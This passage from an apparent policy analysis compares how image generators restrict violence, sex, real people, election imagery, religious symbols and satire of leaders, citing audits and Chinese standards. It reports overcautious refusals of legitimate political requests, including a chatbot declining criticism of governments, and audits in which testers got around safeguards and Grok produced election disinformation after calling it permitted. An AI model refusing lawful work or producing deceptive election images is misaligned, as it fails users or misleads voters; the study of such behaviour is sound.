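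"Glorify" is a little easier to judge, because admiration sometimes shows in the image. Adobe's policy on published content defines glorification as representing something "as admirable, especially unjustifiably". A picture of a grinning soldier with his boot on a corpse, lit from behind by a golden sunrise, would seem to qualify, but the museum might want it for a display on wartime propaganda. The word "unjustifiably" also adds a moral question. If a regiment commissioned a painting of a bayonet charge to honour its soldiers' courage, viewers would disagree about whether it celebrated courage or killing, and looking at the painting more closely would not settle the disagreement.

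OpenAI applies a similar test in its July 2025 guidelines for images and video, which prohibit content generated to "promote violence". In its 2025 image rules, OpenAI said it was hard to separate harmful graphic violence from violence shown for creative, educational or documentary purposes. It chose to allow more doubtful cases than it had with DALL·E, its earlier series of image models, and to learn from how people used the new model. It also took extra care with users who might be under 18.

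Software can avoid judging intent by detecting violence of any kind. Google Cloud says the "Violence" category of its filters detects "violence-related content" and does not mention whether the violence is gratuitous. Taken literally, that description covers both the museum's painting and the horror poster.

Dividing violent content into finer categories helps somewhat. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*, which covers its Imagen models, lists "War & Conflict", "Violence" and "Death, Harm & Tragedy" as separate attributes, and developers can request a score for each. An app could use these scores to treat an image of a battlefield differently from one of a stabbing in a car park, but not to distinguish a museum's request from that of a man who enjoys looking at injuries.

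### Stricter on sex than on violence

With most of these providers, a novelist illustrating a war story would have more trouble getting an image of a soldier plainly making love to his wife than one of the same soldier bleeding to death in a trench.

Stability AI is the clearest example of a provider that restricts sexual content more than violence. It prohibits content relating to any sexual act, but only "extreme" gore. In its 2025 image rules, OpenAI aimed to prevent all erotic imagery while generally allowing violence in art and fiction. In OpenAI's September 2026 tests, most prompts written to produce gore resulted in a harmless picture, while most sexual prompts were blocked. Google prohibits erotic content in the Gemini app, but prohibits violence only when it is sensational, shocking or gratuitous. The summary of the general policy that Google Cloud gives developers includes sexually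 explicit content, but the only violence it includes is violent extremism.

Midjourney is about equally strict on violent and sexual images. Black Forest Labs has no general ban on either, and is strict about sexual images mainly when they show real people or minors. SpaceXSI partly reverses the usual order, in which sexual images are restricted more than violent ones. Its policy doesn't ban pornography if everyone pictured is an invented adult, but it does ban pictures that promote killing, even if they show only invented adults.

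Adobe has published reasons for treating violence and nudity differently, although it gives them for published content, not generated images. It says its policy on violence is meant to limit the "offline harm" that may result from promoting violence and gore, while its policy on nudity is meant to limit what sensitive users see and to comply with the law.

Adobe's generative rule fits the first goal well. If the danger is that pictures encourage violence, it makes sense to prohibit glorification and allow the museum example. The rule fits the second goal, protecting sensitive viewers, less well, because a designer who generates a nude on her own computer exposes no sensitive user to it. Adobe allows published nudity behind what it calls a Mature Content Wall, and it could treat generated nudes the same way. The second goal also applies to gore, since many people can't stand the sight of blood.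 Adobe partly accepts this, because it keeps graphic gore out of areas that lack such controls.

A better argument for restricting sexual images more than gore is that mistakes with them do more harm to the people pictured. A sexual picture of a real person can wrong that person as soon as someone makes it, and a sexual picture of a child is a serious crime in many countries. Software can't check consent and often misjudges age, so a provider that allows some sexual pictures will sometimes produce sexual pictures of children or of people who didn't consent. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) names non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material as the emerging risks when it introduces early results on the company's safeguards. A filter that wrongly passes a gory battlefield usually upsets someone, which is bad but much less harmful.

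This argument justifies a wide margin of safety for photorealistic pictures of people who could be real, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse an oil painting of Venus or a diagram of a breast, which are very unlikely to harm a real person.

Violence is indispensable to history, news and fiction, so defenders of the difference can also argue that a strict rule would block too much legitimate work. But the same argument applies to nudity, which is indispensable to medicine and has a long history in art. For published content, Adobe lists almost identical exceptions for violence and for nudity, including anatomy diagrams, museum paintings and newsworthy images. It withholds them only from explicit or extreme sexual content. If museum paintings of a naked woman and of a massacre deserve the same allowance when people publish them, it is hard to see why a generator should treat nudity as the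 greater problem.

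## Public figures and other real people

A magazine wants to mock a prime minister who has cut hospital budgets. It asks an image generator to show her on a hospital ward, sawing a leg off an occupied bed. Rules on nudity and gore don't apply to the picture, but it shows a real person who hasn't agreed to appear in it.

Providers handle pictures of real people in four ways. Some block pictures of anyone their software recognises. Some allow a picture unless the person has opted out, and others allow it unless it could harass, defame or deceive. The strictest require the person's consent. OpenAI has used all four approaches at different times or in different products. Its video app Sora, which closed in April 2026, had the most developed consent rules, so the table below includes it.

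On the wording alone, these are the magazine's chances of getting an ink caricature, and of getting a version that looks like a photograph:

| Provider and rule | Caricature | Photorealistic version | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, celebrity filter | Yes | Probably no | Google, by recognising her |
| OpenAI, 2025 opt-out | Yes, unless she has opted out | Probably yes, unless she has opted out | The prime minister, if she objects |
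| OpenAI, 2026 usage policy | Yes | Probably yes | The magazine, by judging whether it could mislead |
| Midjourney | Unclear | Unclear | The magazine, by judging whether it could harm or offend |
| SpaceXSI | Probably yes | Probably yes | The magazine, by judging whether it is lawful |
| Black Forest Labs | Yes | Unclear | The magazine, which may need her consent |
| OpenAI, Sora | Probably no | No | The prime minister, by giving permission |

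### Blocking anyone recognisable

OpenAI tried to stop its older DALL·E models from producing any pictures of public figures, partly by rewriting users' requests. For *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election* (2025), Greene, Norton and Shapiro sent 400 prompts about eight American politicians to DALL·E 3 and two rival services every week from August to November 2024. Every prompt named a politician, but only 1% still did after OpenAI's software had rewritten them. A request for Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president, became a request for a "Caucasian male politician", which prevented satire of Walz as well as deception about him.

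Google's "Celebrity" filter for developers checks both the prompt and the finished picture for photorealistic depictions of famous people. Google Cloud doesn't define "celebrity", so a developer can't tell whether the category includes a prime minister, a former prime minister or the mayor of a small town. It also doesn't distinguish the living from the dead, so the filter might block a photorealistic picture of Winston Churchill for a history lesson. A developer who receives another code, "Celebrity or child", doesn't learn which of the two the filter found.

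Google seems to have been more permissive in its own app. For *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) tested the Nano Banana Pro model in Gemini for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. Nine prompts involved public figures, including Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky, and the model produced pictures of them every time. Chomnalez and Rubinson found no published Google policy against such pictures.

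Blocking images of public figures protects people who have never heard of the tool, and nobody has to guess at a user's motives. It also treats politicians of every party alike, at least if the software works. But it gives the most protection from mockery to the people with the most power. A celebrity filter does nothing for an unknown woman whose former boyfriend uploads her photograph, because it cannot recognise her. It also makes no allowance for news or satire, and even a signed licence may not help, as the artist whose case appeared on Google's developer forum apparently found.

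Blocking can also be inconsistent. Greene and colleagues found that when OpenAI blocked one version of a prompt in 2024, it blocked a reworded version only about a quarter of the time.

### Letting people opt out

In March 2025, OpenAI stopped blocking images of adult public figures and let them opt out instead. It still tried to block photorealistic images of public figures under 18, and it applied its usual rules on violence, hate and erotic content to everyone. OpenAI said the change would allow uses such as satire, political speech, education and history.

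Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that OpenAI did not want to decide who was "important enough" for protection, so it offered the opt-out to anyone its models could depict. On that account, a public figure is in effect anyone whose face the model can draw from a name. This might include a moderately successful tennis player but exclude a cabinet minister in a small country. OpenAI's July 2025 guidelines offer the form to "public figures" but don't define the term.

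The person in the picture has to discover that the model can draw her, find the form, and then start again with any other company that has a similar system. By then, people may already be sharing the picture she objects to. OpenAI didn't explain in either document whether families could fill in the form for relatives who have died.

The best argument for letting public figures opt out is that most pictures of famous people harm nobody, and the few people who object have a remedy. But failing to fill in a form is not the same as consenting. That objection is strong for a singer or an athlete, but for a head of government the stronger objection is that an opt-out gives her too much control over how she is depicted. OpenAI's wording doesn't exclude politicians, so a prime minister who disliked cartoons could apparently stop the model from drawing her at all. A magazine using the model could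 then satirise only politicians who hadn't opted out.

OpenAI also treated uploaded pictures more strictly than names, requiring consent for edits even when the subject was a public figure. The magazine could therefore request the hospital scene by typing the prime minister's name, but not by uploading her official portrait, even if the results were identical. This rule makes sense as protection for private people, whom the model can usually depict only from a photograph, but it makes little sense for a prime minister.

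### Testing for harm or deception

Midjourney forbids any picture of a real person that could be used to harass, abuse, defame or otherwise harm that person. The rule protects private people and public figures alike, so Midjourney doesn't need to define a public figure for it. Read literally, the rule would forbid almost any realistic portrait, because someone could put even a flattering picture of a doctor in an advertisement for fake medicine. Midjourney presumably means pictures that people are likely to misuse.

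A separate Midjourney rule forbids "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures". This seems to reverse the usual standard, which is that politicians have to tolerate more ridicule than private citizens because voters need to be able to criticise them. The prime minister's supporters would probably find the hospital picture offensive, and the magazine may well want it to be inflammatory. Near an election, the picture could also break Midjourney's ban on trying to influence the outcome.

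The magazine has fewer problems with SpaceXSI's policy, whose rules on real people mostly protect privacy, which a joke about a politician's budget doesn't invade. OpenAI now relies largely on a harm test too, since its 2026 usage policy combines its rule against confusing likenesses with bans on defamation and impersonation.

A rule against deceptive images favours absurd satire over plausible satire. Few people would believe a picture of a prime minister sawing through a hospital bed. A picture of her drinking champagne on an empty ward would make much the same joke, but many people would take it for a real photograph. OpenAI's rule would probably allow the first picture and prohibit the second. Black Forest Labs considers what a reasonable viewer would believe, so it would reach a similar result, but it also restricts realistic pictures that are "degrading", as satire usually is.

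A label can make a realistic picture acceptable. Midjourney prohibits users from intentionally misleading people about a picture's nature or source, so a newspaper could illustrate a trial where cameras were banned, as long as it told readers that the picture was generated. But other people can remove the label. Chomnalez and Rubinson found that users could easily crop out the visible watermark on Nano Banana Pro's pictures. Viewers also can't count on a chatbot to recognise a fake. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most of the chatbots in one study couldn't identify AI-generated media, even when they had made it themselves.

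Tests based on harm to the person depicted work poorly when that person is dead. Nobody can harass a dead person, and English law doesn't recognise defamation of the dead. If a user generated a fake picture of a dead politician taking a bribe, Midjourney might have to rely on its separate ban on misinformation.

The case for a harm test is that it prohibits pictures only for the harm they do, leaving satire, biography and ordinary fun alone. Its main weakness is that the harm usually depends on how people later use the picture. The magazine's caricature is harmless in the magazine, and the champagne picture might be harmless too, until someone posts it without the caption. A provider has to decide before the picture is used, and the user, who may know most about how it will be used, may also intend harm.

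### Requiring consent

By October 2025, people were using OpenAI's Sora to make realistic videos of famous people without their consent. The *Breaking Bad* actor Bryan Cranston complained, as did the families of the comedians Robin Williams and George Carlin and of Martin Luther King Jr., according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). OpenAI paused videos of King, and on 20 October it issued a joint statement with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies. SiliconANGLE's *Open AI to crack down on deepfakes after backlash in Hollywood* (2025) quotes OpenAI's promise that people would be able to determine "how and whether they can be simulated".

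OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes two ways that Sora established consent as of March 2026. People could turn their own face and voice into a "character", choose who might use it, see every video that included it (even other users' drafts), and withdraw permission at any time. OpenAI tried to block depictions of public figures who had not made a character. For photographs of friends and family, the user only had to declare that the people in them had agreed.

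With a character, the person depicted makes the decision, whereas with a declaration, OpenAI has to take the word of a user who wants the video and so has a reason to say yes. OpenAI partly compensated for this by putting tighter limits on videos made from photographs than on videos made with characters.

Performers have a good argument for requiring consent, because their faces and voices are part of how they earn a living. MPR News (2025) quotes a United Talent Agency statement that the future of creative industries depends on "controls, protections, and rightful compensation". Private people also have a good argument, because they never chose public life and few have an agency or a union to complain for them.

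The argument is much weaker for a head of government. A prime minister is unlikely to approve a video of herself sawing up a hospital bed, so a consent rule gives the target of satire a veto over it. A news organisation reconstructing a minister's secret meeting would face the same veto. Clearly labelling the video as satire or a reconstruction wouldn't help, because the rule would still require consent.

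It is also unclear how a consent rule should apply to the dead. King's case shows that a complaint can get a company to act, but only if there are relatives or an estate to notice the videos and object. Nobody can consent on behalf of Napoleon, but that is a poor reason to ban pictures of him. OpenAI's March 2026 description of Sora's rules does not mention the dead.

It would be more sensible to require consent for photographs of private people and to judge pictures of politicians by whether they deceive. OpenAI's 2025 rules came close to this, but they let politicians opt out and required their consent for edits.

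### Election images in 2024

Rules about real people miss a large part of election misinformation, because a faked picture of ballot fraud does not have to show anyone recognisable. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a non-profit that campaigns against online hate and misinformation, demonstrated this in March 2024. It tested 40 prompts about the American presidential election, half about candidates and half about voting, on each of four tools: Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator and DreamStudio, an app from Stability AI. The testers started with plain requests, then tried to get around the safeguards, and counted a failure whenever a tool produced a realistic and misleading picture.

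The tools failed in 41% of the 160 attempts, and Midjourney failed in 65%. ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator blocked every misleading picture of a candidate but produced misleading pictures about voting in 55% and 75% of attempts. OpenAI's written rules at the time covered both ballot boxes and politicians, but its safeguards reliably stopped only the pictures of politicians. DreamStudio's overall failure rate of 35% understates how permissive it was, because it rarely refused a request and often avoided failing only because its pictures were poorly drawn.

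Within weeks, Midjourney began blocking pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Its chief executive, David Holz, told users "I don't really care about political speech" and said he didn't want to spend all his time policing it, according to Nover's *Midjourney quiets down politics*. When GZERO, Nover's publication, asked for a picture of the two men shaking hands, Midjourney refused. The block on the two men was much broader than the company's written ban on campaign images.

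The block may have been incomplete at first. Dawn reported that in a second test that year, the Center got misleading pictures from Midjourney in half of the attempts involving Biden and Trump, while ChatGPT failed in only about 3% of all its tests. By August 2024, Midjourney was refusing every request for either man, according to a NewsGuard audit. Grok had far fewer restrictions. The Independent's *X's AI tool Grok lacks effective guardrails preventing election disinformation* reports that the Center found Grok lacked effective guardrails and would make convincing fake pictures of both Trump and Kamala Harris.

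Stability AI changed its enforcement even more abruptly. Greene and colleagues found that it blocked almost none of their prompts until late October, and then about 64% of them. It blocked 96% of prompts about people on a presidential ticket, but only 31.5% of those about other politicians. The extra blocking stopped two weeks after the election. Greene and colleagues saw no clear change in Stability AI's published policy that explained this, so a user who read the rules in September and again in November could not have known that the enforced definition had changed.

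### Tests around the 2026 midterms

Midjourney and OpenAI restrict even honest election images, such as the council candidate's poster, while Google restricts only deceptive ones. OpenAI also bans election interference and "demobilization activities", which presumably means efforts to discourage people from voting.

In February 2026, NewsGuard asked three image generators for pictures of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein with five politicians, including Trump, Benjamin Netanyahu and Emmanuel Macron. Grok made all five and Gemini declined only the one of Trump, according to The Star's *AI tools fabricate Epstein images ‘in seconds’, study says* (2026). ChatGPT declined all five, according to Geo News' *AI tools fabricate Epstein images 'in seconds', study says*. Five requests per tool is a small sample, but ChatGPT's refusals fit a policy of judging images by their potential harm. OpenAI had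 stopped blocking images merely because they showed public figures, but it lists "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" among the content its safeguards should catch.

ChatGPT did much worse in the autumn. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), published a week before the November midterms, reports that OpenAI's new image generator made pictures supporting false claims about candidates 80% of the time. In OpenAI's own figures from September, by contrast, only 0.35% of its rule-breaking political prompts got a prohibited picture past the safeguards on the main version of ChatGPT Images 2.5.

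Both figures may be accurate, because the two organisations were counting different things and may have tested different models. In OpenAI's test, about 90% of the political prompts produced a picture that its automated grader rated acceptable. NewsGuard counted pictures that advanced a false claim. A realistic picture of a candidate at an event that never happened could therefore pass OpenAI's test and fail NewsGuard's. OpenAI doesn't publish the pictures its grader accepted, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

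The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested the major AI tools on false claims about voting. Lawrence Norden, who helped write the study, said every tool it used produced at least a fair number of deceptive images or other media. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), he also recalled that Grok had helped with a request for deceptive election material after responding that election disinformation was not a disallowed activity. Norden thought Grok was drawing on a published list of forbidden uses, which didn't include elections. In later runs, Grok complied without this remark.

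The Center repeated its image tests on six generators in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real safety improvements at only one company.

Some of the most damaging fakes about a politician may not need their picture. CORRECTIV, a German investigative newsroom, asked four chatbots for fake posts made to look like they came from real news organisations, including one announcing that the German chancellor had resigned. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot produced fakes and Meta AI refused, according to Notebookcheck. Such a post needs only a convincing logo and headline, so an opt-out or a celebrity filter wouldn't stop it, but a ban on deception or impersonation would cover it.

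None of these tests measures how much the pictures affected the election. NewsGuard counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms across 12 platforms by 26 October, but EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) points out that this count doesn't show that every claim was AI-generated. The 2026 tests also counted only the deceptive pictures that tools produced, not the honest ones they refused. A company could therefore get a perfect score by refusing every political picture, including the magazine's caricature and a handshake between two candidates.

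## Religious, political and culturally specific images

A Hindu shopkeeper might want to make a Diwali card with a red swastika for good luck. A Jewish customer who sees the card may think first of the Nazis. Providers publish far more about nudity than about images like this, and the shopkeeper would struggle to learn from their policies whether the card is allowed.

Most policies cover religious, political and culturally specific images only through rules against hatred of groups of people. Adobe bans "hateful or highly offensive content that attacks or dehumanizes a group" on grounds such as race, religion or disability. For the Gemini app, Google rules out statements that dehumanise people or call for discrimination because of a legally protected characteristic. Both rules protect believers rather than their beliefs. A cartoon of a Hindu god asleep at his desk in a call centre might upset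 many Hindus, but it doesn't attack them, so neither rule clearly covers it. Midjourney goes further and bans content that people may view as "in some way derogatory to a community", which could include the cartoon. None of these rules names a faith, a sacred sign or a national leader.

Companies have understandable reasons for being vague about religious and political images. They can describe a severed limb without knowing who will see it, but whether a picture of a prophet or a president gives offence depends on who sees it and where. Publishing a list of prohibited images would also force companies to take sides, since one that protected Muhammad but not Jesus would have to defend the omission. The list would also show trolls which pictures hurt people most.

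OpenAI's published rules on politics used to cover more. *SafeVision* (2025), a paper about an image filter, quotes an older OpenAI category called "Political", which covered politicians, ballot boxes, protests and anything else people might use to influence the political process. OpenAI's current policy concentrates on campaigns and election interference. OpenAI's Joanne Jang, quoted in Willison (2025), described a move away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" and wrote that employees of AI labs should not be the arbiters of what people may create. But OpenAI's filters still have to separate acceptable pictures from unacceptable ones, so its employees still make many of these choices, in a form that users can't read.

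The older approach could block legitimate images. *SafeVision* defines political content to include posters, slogans, memes and graffiti, so a filter that blocked everything in the category would block a museum's poster about the suffragettes. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports that OpenAI's DALL·E 3 generated pictures for the prompts "a nationalist president" and "a Franco official", but a filter then blocked them. Neither prompt praises anyone, and the second would suit a Spanish textbook on Francisco Franco's dictatorship.

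### The swastika

Hindus, Buddhists and Jains have used the swastika as a sacred sign for many centuries. The Nazis used it for twenty-five years, and people in Europe and North America now associate it mainly with Nazism.

OpenAI's 2025 image rules are unusually specific about hateful symbols. Users may generate them "in a critical, educational, or otherwise neutral context", provided they don't clearly praise or endorse extremist agendas. A history teacher can therefore generate a picture of Nazi flags at the 1936 Olympics, and a cartoonist can generate one of a man dropping a Nazi flag into a dustbin.

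The Diwali card doesn't fit this rule neatly. The shopkeeper is using the swastika to wish people luck, which isn't criticism, teaching or neutral use. The sensible reading is that the rule doesn't apply because her swastika isn't a hateful symbol, but OpenAI didn't spell this out. Even on that reading, its software has to distinguish her swastika from a hateful one.

A swastika's appearance helps a little in telling a Nazi one from a Hindu one. The Nazi version is usually black and tilted, on a white disc, while a Hindu one is often red or yellow and upright, with a dot in each quarter. But the Nazis sometimes used upright swastikas too, and a neo-Nazi can ask for a red one with dots. The word "Diwali" in the prompt is probably better evidence than the swastika's appearance, but anyone can type it.

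Adobe's rule seems to allow the shopkeeper's card, because it attacks nobody. It is less clear whether the rule bans a Nazi flag on a plain background. That picture shows no victim, so to ban it Adobe would have to treat the flag itself as an attack on Jews and others. Midjourney bans images that "can be viewed as racist" and asks users to consider how others might see their pictures. Under that rule, the card could be banned because a viewer who knows nothing about Hinduism thinks it is racist.

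A worldwide ban on swastikas would spare Holocaust survivors and their families some distress, but it would also deprive more than a billion people of an ordinary religious sign and take useful pictures away from museums and anti-Nazi cartoonists. Allowing every swastika would let worshippers make religious cards, but it would also let neo-Nazis make posters. OpenAI's rule does less harm than either policy, though the software will sometimes refuse a worshipper and sometimes let propaganda through. The rule is fairly close to German law, which bans the public display of Nazi symbols but exempts art, research and teaching.

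Young people may lose access to more legitimate images than adults do. OpenAI applied stricter protections against extremist content to users it believed were under 18, so a pupil might be unable to generate a picture for her homework that her teacher could.

It is unclear how much of the 2025 rule still applies. OpenAI tested "Hate" and "Extremism" as separate categories in September 2026, but its system card doesn't repeat the rule on symbols or specify which category a swastika belongs to.

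### The Prophet Muhammad and other religious figures

OpenAI's usage policy doesn't mention religious figures or religious satire. The September card lists both under "Other", a category that a note describes as less common content "that should be protected against". OpenAI's April card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 mentions neither.

OpenAI presumably means only certain pictures of religious figures, since the note, read literally, would make every nativity scene a problem. But it doesn't explain which pictures it means. The test results don't settle the question, because OpenAI gives only combined rates for a category that also includes attempts to get around the safeguards and faked pictures of real people.

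A single rule about "religious figures" would treat requests the same way even when the objections to them have little in common. An art historian might want to reconstruct a damaged Persian miniature of Muhammad's night journey to heaven, a parish might want a nativity scene for its Christmas newsletter, and a magazine might want an image of Jesus queueing at a food bank outside a cathedral with golden doors.

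Many Muslims believe that nobody should depict Muhammad, however respectfully, so they would object even to a historian's picture of him. Other Muslims have disagreed, and Persian and Ottoman painters made pictures of him for Muslim patrons, sometimes with a veil over his face. Most Christians, by contrast, are used to pictures of Jesus and would object only to an insulting one. Hindus and Buddhists pray before images, so they too are more likely to object to how an artist treats a sacred figure than to the picture's existence.

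A ban on depicting any religious figure would respect the stricter Muslim view, but it would deny the parish its nativity scene and Hindus their pictures of Ganesha. A ban on insulting religious figures would probably block the magazine's image but allow the historian's miniature, which would still offend many Muslims. A special rule for Muhammad would avoid most of these problems, but Christians and Hindus could fairly ask why their complaints counted for less. The rule would also take one side in a dispute among Muslims about depicting him.

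Adobe's and Google's rules on hatred would allow all three pictures, since none attacks a group. The rules work less well for harsher satire. In 2005 the Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten* printed a cartoon of Muhammad with a bomb in his turban. Its defenders thought it criticised terrorists who claim to act for Islam, whereas its critics thought it portrayed all Muslims as terrorists. Under a rule about attacks on groups, the cartoon would be hateful only on the critics' reading, so a moderator would have to choose between the two readings.

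Dreamina, an image service from CapCut, a video-editing app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, addresses satire more openly. It prohibits attacks on people because of their religion, tribe or caste, but may make exceptions for satirical, artistic and educational content. The magazine and the historian could both cite that clause, but the company decides whether it applies, as Google does with its own.

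Fear of violence is the strongest reason for treating some religious images differently. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for cultural blind spots in how software assesses image requests, compares automated judges that have no particular cultural background with judges instructed to act as regional specialists. The Middle East specialist's instructions include knowledge of "blasphemy and desecration provocations that trigger real violence". A judge without that knowledge might classify a request for a burning book as harmless, even if a specialist could identify the book as the Quran from the details.

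A provider that blocks a picture because it could provoke violence may save lives. But if it protects only the faiths whose extremists threaten people, it rewards the threats and gives a peaceful minority less protection because it is peaceful. It may also silence Muslims who criticise their own clergy. I think it would be better to treat likely violence as a reason to look closely at a request.

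### Satire of heads of state

In 2022 Midjourney blocked pictures of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. According to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023), he was the only world leader it blocked. Users could still generate pictures of Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin.

Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, said on the chat service Discord that the company blocked images of Xi Jinping to "minimize drama" and because he thought political satire of China's leaders would eventually put people in China at risk for using Midjourney. Fox News reports that, according to Holz, Midjourney blocked Xi only after some users abused the tool. Holz wouldn't publish the full list of restricted terms, which also included "Afghanistan", according to Techdirt.

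Holz's concern for Chinese users has some basis. Midjourney describes itself as "open-by-default", so a user in China could come across a mocking picture of Xi made by somebody in Canada. The argument would be much weaker for a service that keeps pictures private.

But the block applied to everyone. Chinese officials were the most likely to take offence, but the block stopped Taiwanese cartoonists and Chinese exiles, among others, from using the tool to mock Xi, and they may have more reason than most to want to. Midjourney could have hidden such pictures from users in China, or blocked only requests from there. Either would have restricted users elsewhere less, though some pictures would still have reached China.

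Blocking a name or a face also does little about coded satire. Chinese internet users have long mocked Xi Jinping by comparing him to Winnie-the-Pooh. A filter that recognised only Xi would miss pictures of the bear used to mock him, and blocking every picture of the bear would also block harmless ones.

Midjourney blocked images of Biden and Donald Trump in 2024 for a different reason. Holz said it was time to "put some foots down on election-related stuff for a bit", according to PBS's *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms* (2024). That reason no longer applies once the election is over, whereas the reason for blocking Xi has no obvious end. Midjourney's current guidelines don't mention Xi, so users can't tell from them whether images of him are still blocked.

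Language models sometimes refuse political requests for reasons like Holz's. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, studied refusals in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). It quotes one in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 warned that material criticising governments could "potentially put individuals at risk". The Board found that some refusals gave no explanation, while others cited law, policy or safety. The study covers written answers, but a cartoonist who doesn't know whether a law or a company's preference stopped her also can't tell whether another tool would help.

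Laws against insulting a monarch make it harder still for providers to decide what to prohibit. In Thailand, a person who insults the king can go to prison for up to 15 years. If a student in Toronto and a student in Bangkok each ask for a cartoon of the Thai king as a balloon seller, the picture is lawful in Toronto but could lead to a prison sentence for the student in Bangkok.

Adobe forbids users to break "applicable laws", so its policy can prohibit a cartoon mocking the Thai king in Bangkok and allow it in Toronto, without a specific rule about royalty. This way, Adobe doesn't have to impose Thai law on Canadians. But its rule in Thailand is as strict as Thai law, and users there have to know that law to understand the rule.

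Banning images that mock the king worldwide would protect the Bangkok student from a prosecution she may not have foreseen. But it would also stop Thai exiles from using the service to mock him, and other governments could demand similar bans. Allowing the images everywhere would respect the exiles but might leave the student with a file on her laptop that could get her prosecuted. Warning users in Thailand would at least let her make an informed choice, though Thai authorities might not tolerate a service that offered that choice.

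### China's safety standard

Chinese regulators have written down many of the categories that American companies leave vague. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is a national standard for companies that offer generative AI to the public. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers images as well as text, sound and video. Its appendix lists 31 risks in five groups:

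- Eight risks concern "socialist core values". They include subverting state power, harming the national image, encouraging separatism, promoting ethnic hatred and spreading harmful falsehoods. Pornography and the promotion of violence are in this group too.
- Nine concern discrimination, including discrimination over beliefs, ethnicity, nationality, region and occupation.
- Five concern business, such as infringing intellectual property and disclosing trade secrets.
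- Seven concern other people's rights, such as using someone's likeness without permission or damaging their reputation.
- Two concern inaccurate or unhelpful content in sensitive services, such as medical information.

The standard names these risks but doesn't define them. For example, it doesn't explain when a picture harms the national image. Providers have to write their own procedures for recognising each risk, so a Chinese user who reads the standard still won't know exactly which images a company prohibits.

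The appendix on testing is much more precise. It calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. It also calls for updating the library at least once a week, which would let providers add a new nickname for a politician soon after people start using it.

Providers also need two sets of at least 500 test questions each. A model should refuse at least 95% of the first set, which covers the risks to socialist core values and the kinds of discrimination. It should refuse no more than 5% of the second set, which covers subjects such as China's political system, beliefs, customs, history and heroic martyrs. A company therefore can't pass by refusing everything political. An image generator could fail the second test by refusing to draw the Long March, the Communist army's retreat in the 1930s, and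 might fail the first by drawing the marchers as cowards.

It is uncertain how strictly companies follow these requirements. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, questions whether regulators can enforce its tougher measures when Chinese companies face intense competition and update their models quickly. But Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek almost certainly know about the standard, since they helped draft it.

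### The rules of Chinese image services

Chinese services also publish rules for users, and some are more explicit than the standard. Tongyi's *通义用户服务协议* (2025) is the user agreement for an AI assistant from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and it covers generated images. Youku's *人工智能生成服务使用规则* (2024) governs AI tools, including an image generator, on Alibaba's video site. Qwen's *使用政策* (2025) is a shorter and newer policy for another Alibaba assistant.

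| Service | Nation and politics | Religion and custom |
|---|---|---|
| Tongyi | No harming national honour or profaning heroes and martyrs | No undermining state religious policy; no promoting cults or "feudal superstition" |
| Youku | Content must fit socialist core values; no harming national honour | No violating ethnic customs; no promoting cults or superstition |
| Qwen | No improper comment on disasters | No inciting discrimination against groups or regions |
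| Dreamina | No serious abuse of public figures, but some criticism allowed | No attacks on people over religion, tribe or caste |

Qwen's policy looks the most permissive of the three Alibaba documents, but it also prohibits breaking the law, so it still bans much of the content it doesn't list. It forbids users to evade its checks with altered characters or words that sound alike, a common way of disguising political jokes in Chinese.

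China's rules on religion protect state policy as well as believers. Suppose a Tibetan Buddhist asks for a portrait of the Dalai Lama for her shrine. The Chinese government regards him as a separatist, so a provider would probably class the portrait as a threat to national unity and refuse to make it. A ban on superstition could also stop a village temple from making a poster for its fortune-teller.

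Tongyi's rule on heroes and martyrs protects their names, portraits and deeds. A dead soldier's grandchildren may welcome this protection from mockery. But the rule also prohibits "denying" heroic deeds, so an illustrator could break it with a careful picture of a battle that contradicts the official account.

These users can face more than a refusal. Tongyi may report illegal conduct to the authorities and hand over a user's records, and Youku commits to keeping records of prohibited content and reporting it. A satirist in China therefore takes a risk by asking for a picture, even if the software never makes it.

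Tongyi's agreement is governed by Chinese law and has no separate content rules for users abroad, so a Tibetan in Paris would face the same restrictions as one in Lhasa. An undated English usage policy on Alibaba's server for legal terms bans discrimination, disinformation and extreme gore, but lacks the Tongyi agreement's clauses on national honour, martyrs and state religious policy. It doesn't name the product it covers, so it may not apply to the same models.

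Dreamina's rules likewise contain no such clauses, and its exception for satire would be hard to reconcile with Tongyi's ban on profaning martyrs. Having separate rules for each market lets a Chinese company serve satirists abroad without breaking the law at home, but it doesn't help satirists in places such as Lhasa, who need the exception more.

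## How a written rule becomes a working filter

Providers enforce their rules with software, and at several points that software can make the enforced definition stricter or looser than the written one. This section starts with a request to ChatGPT because OpenAI has described its system in some detail.

### The stages of a request

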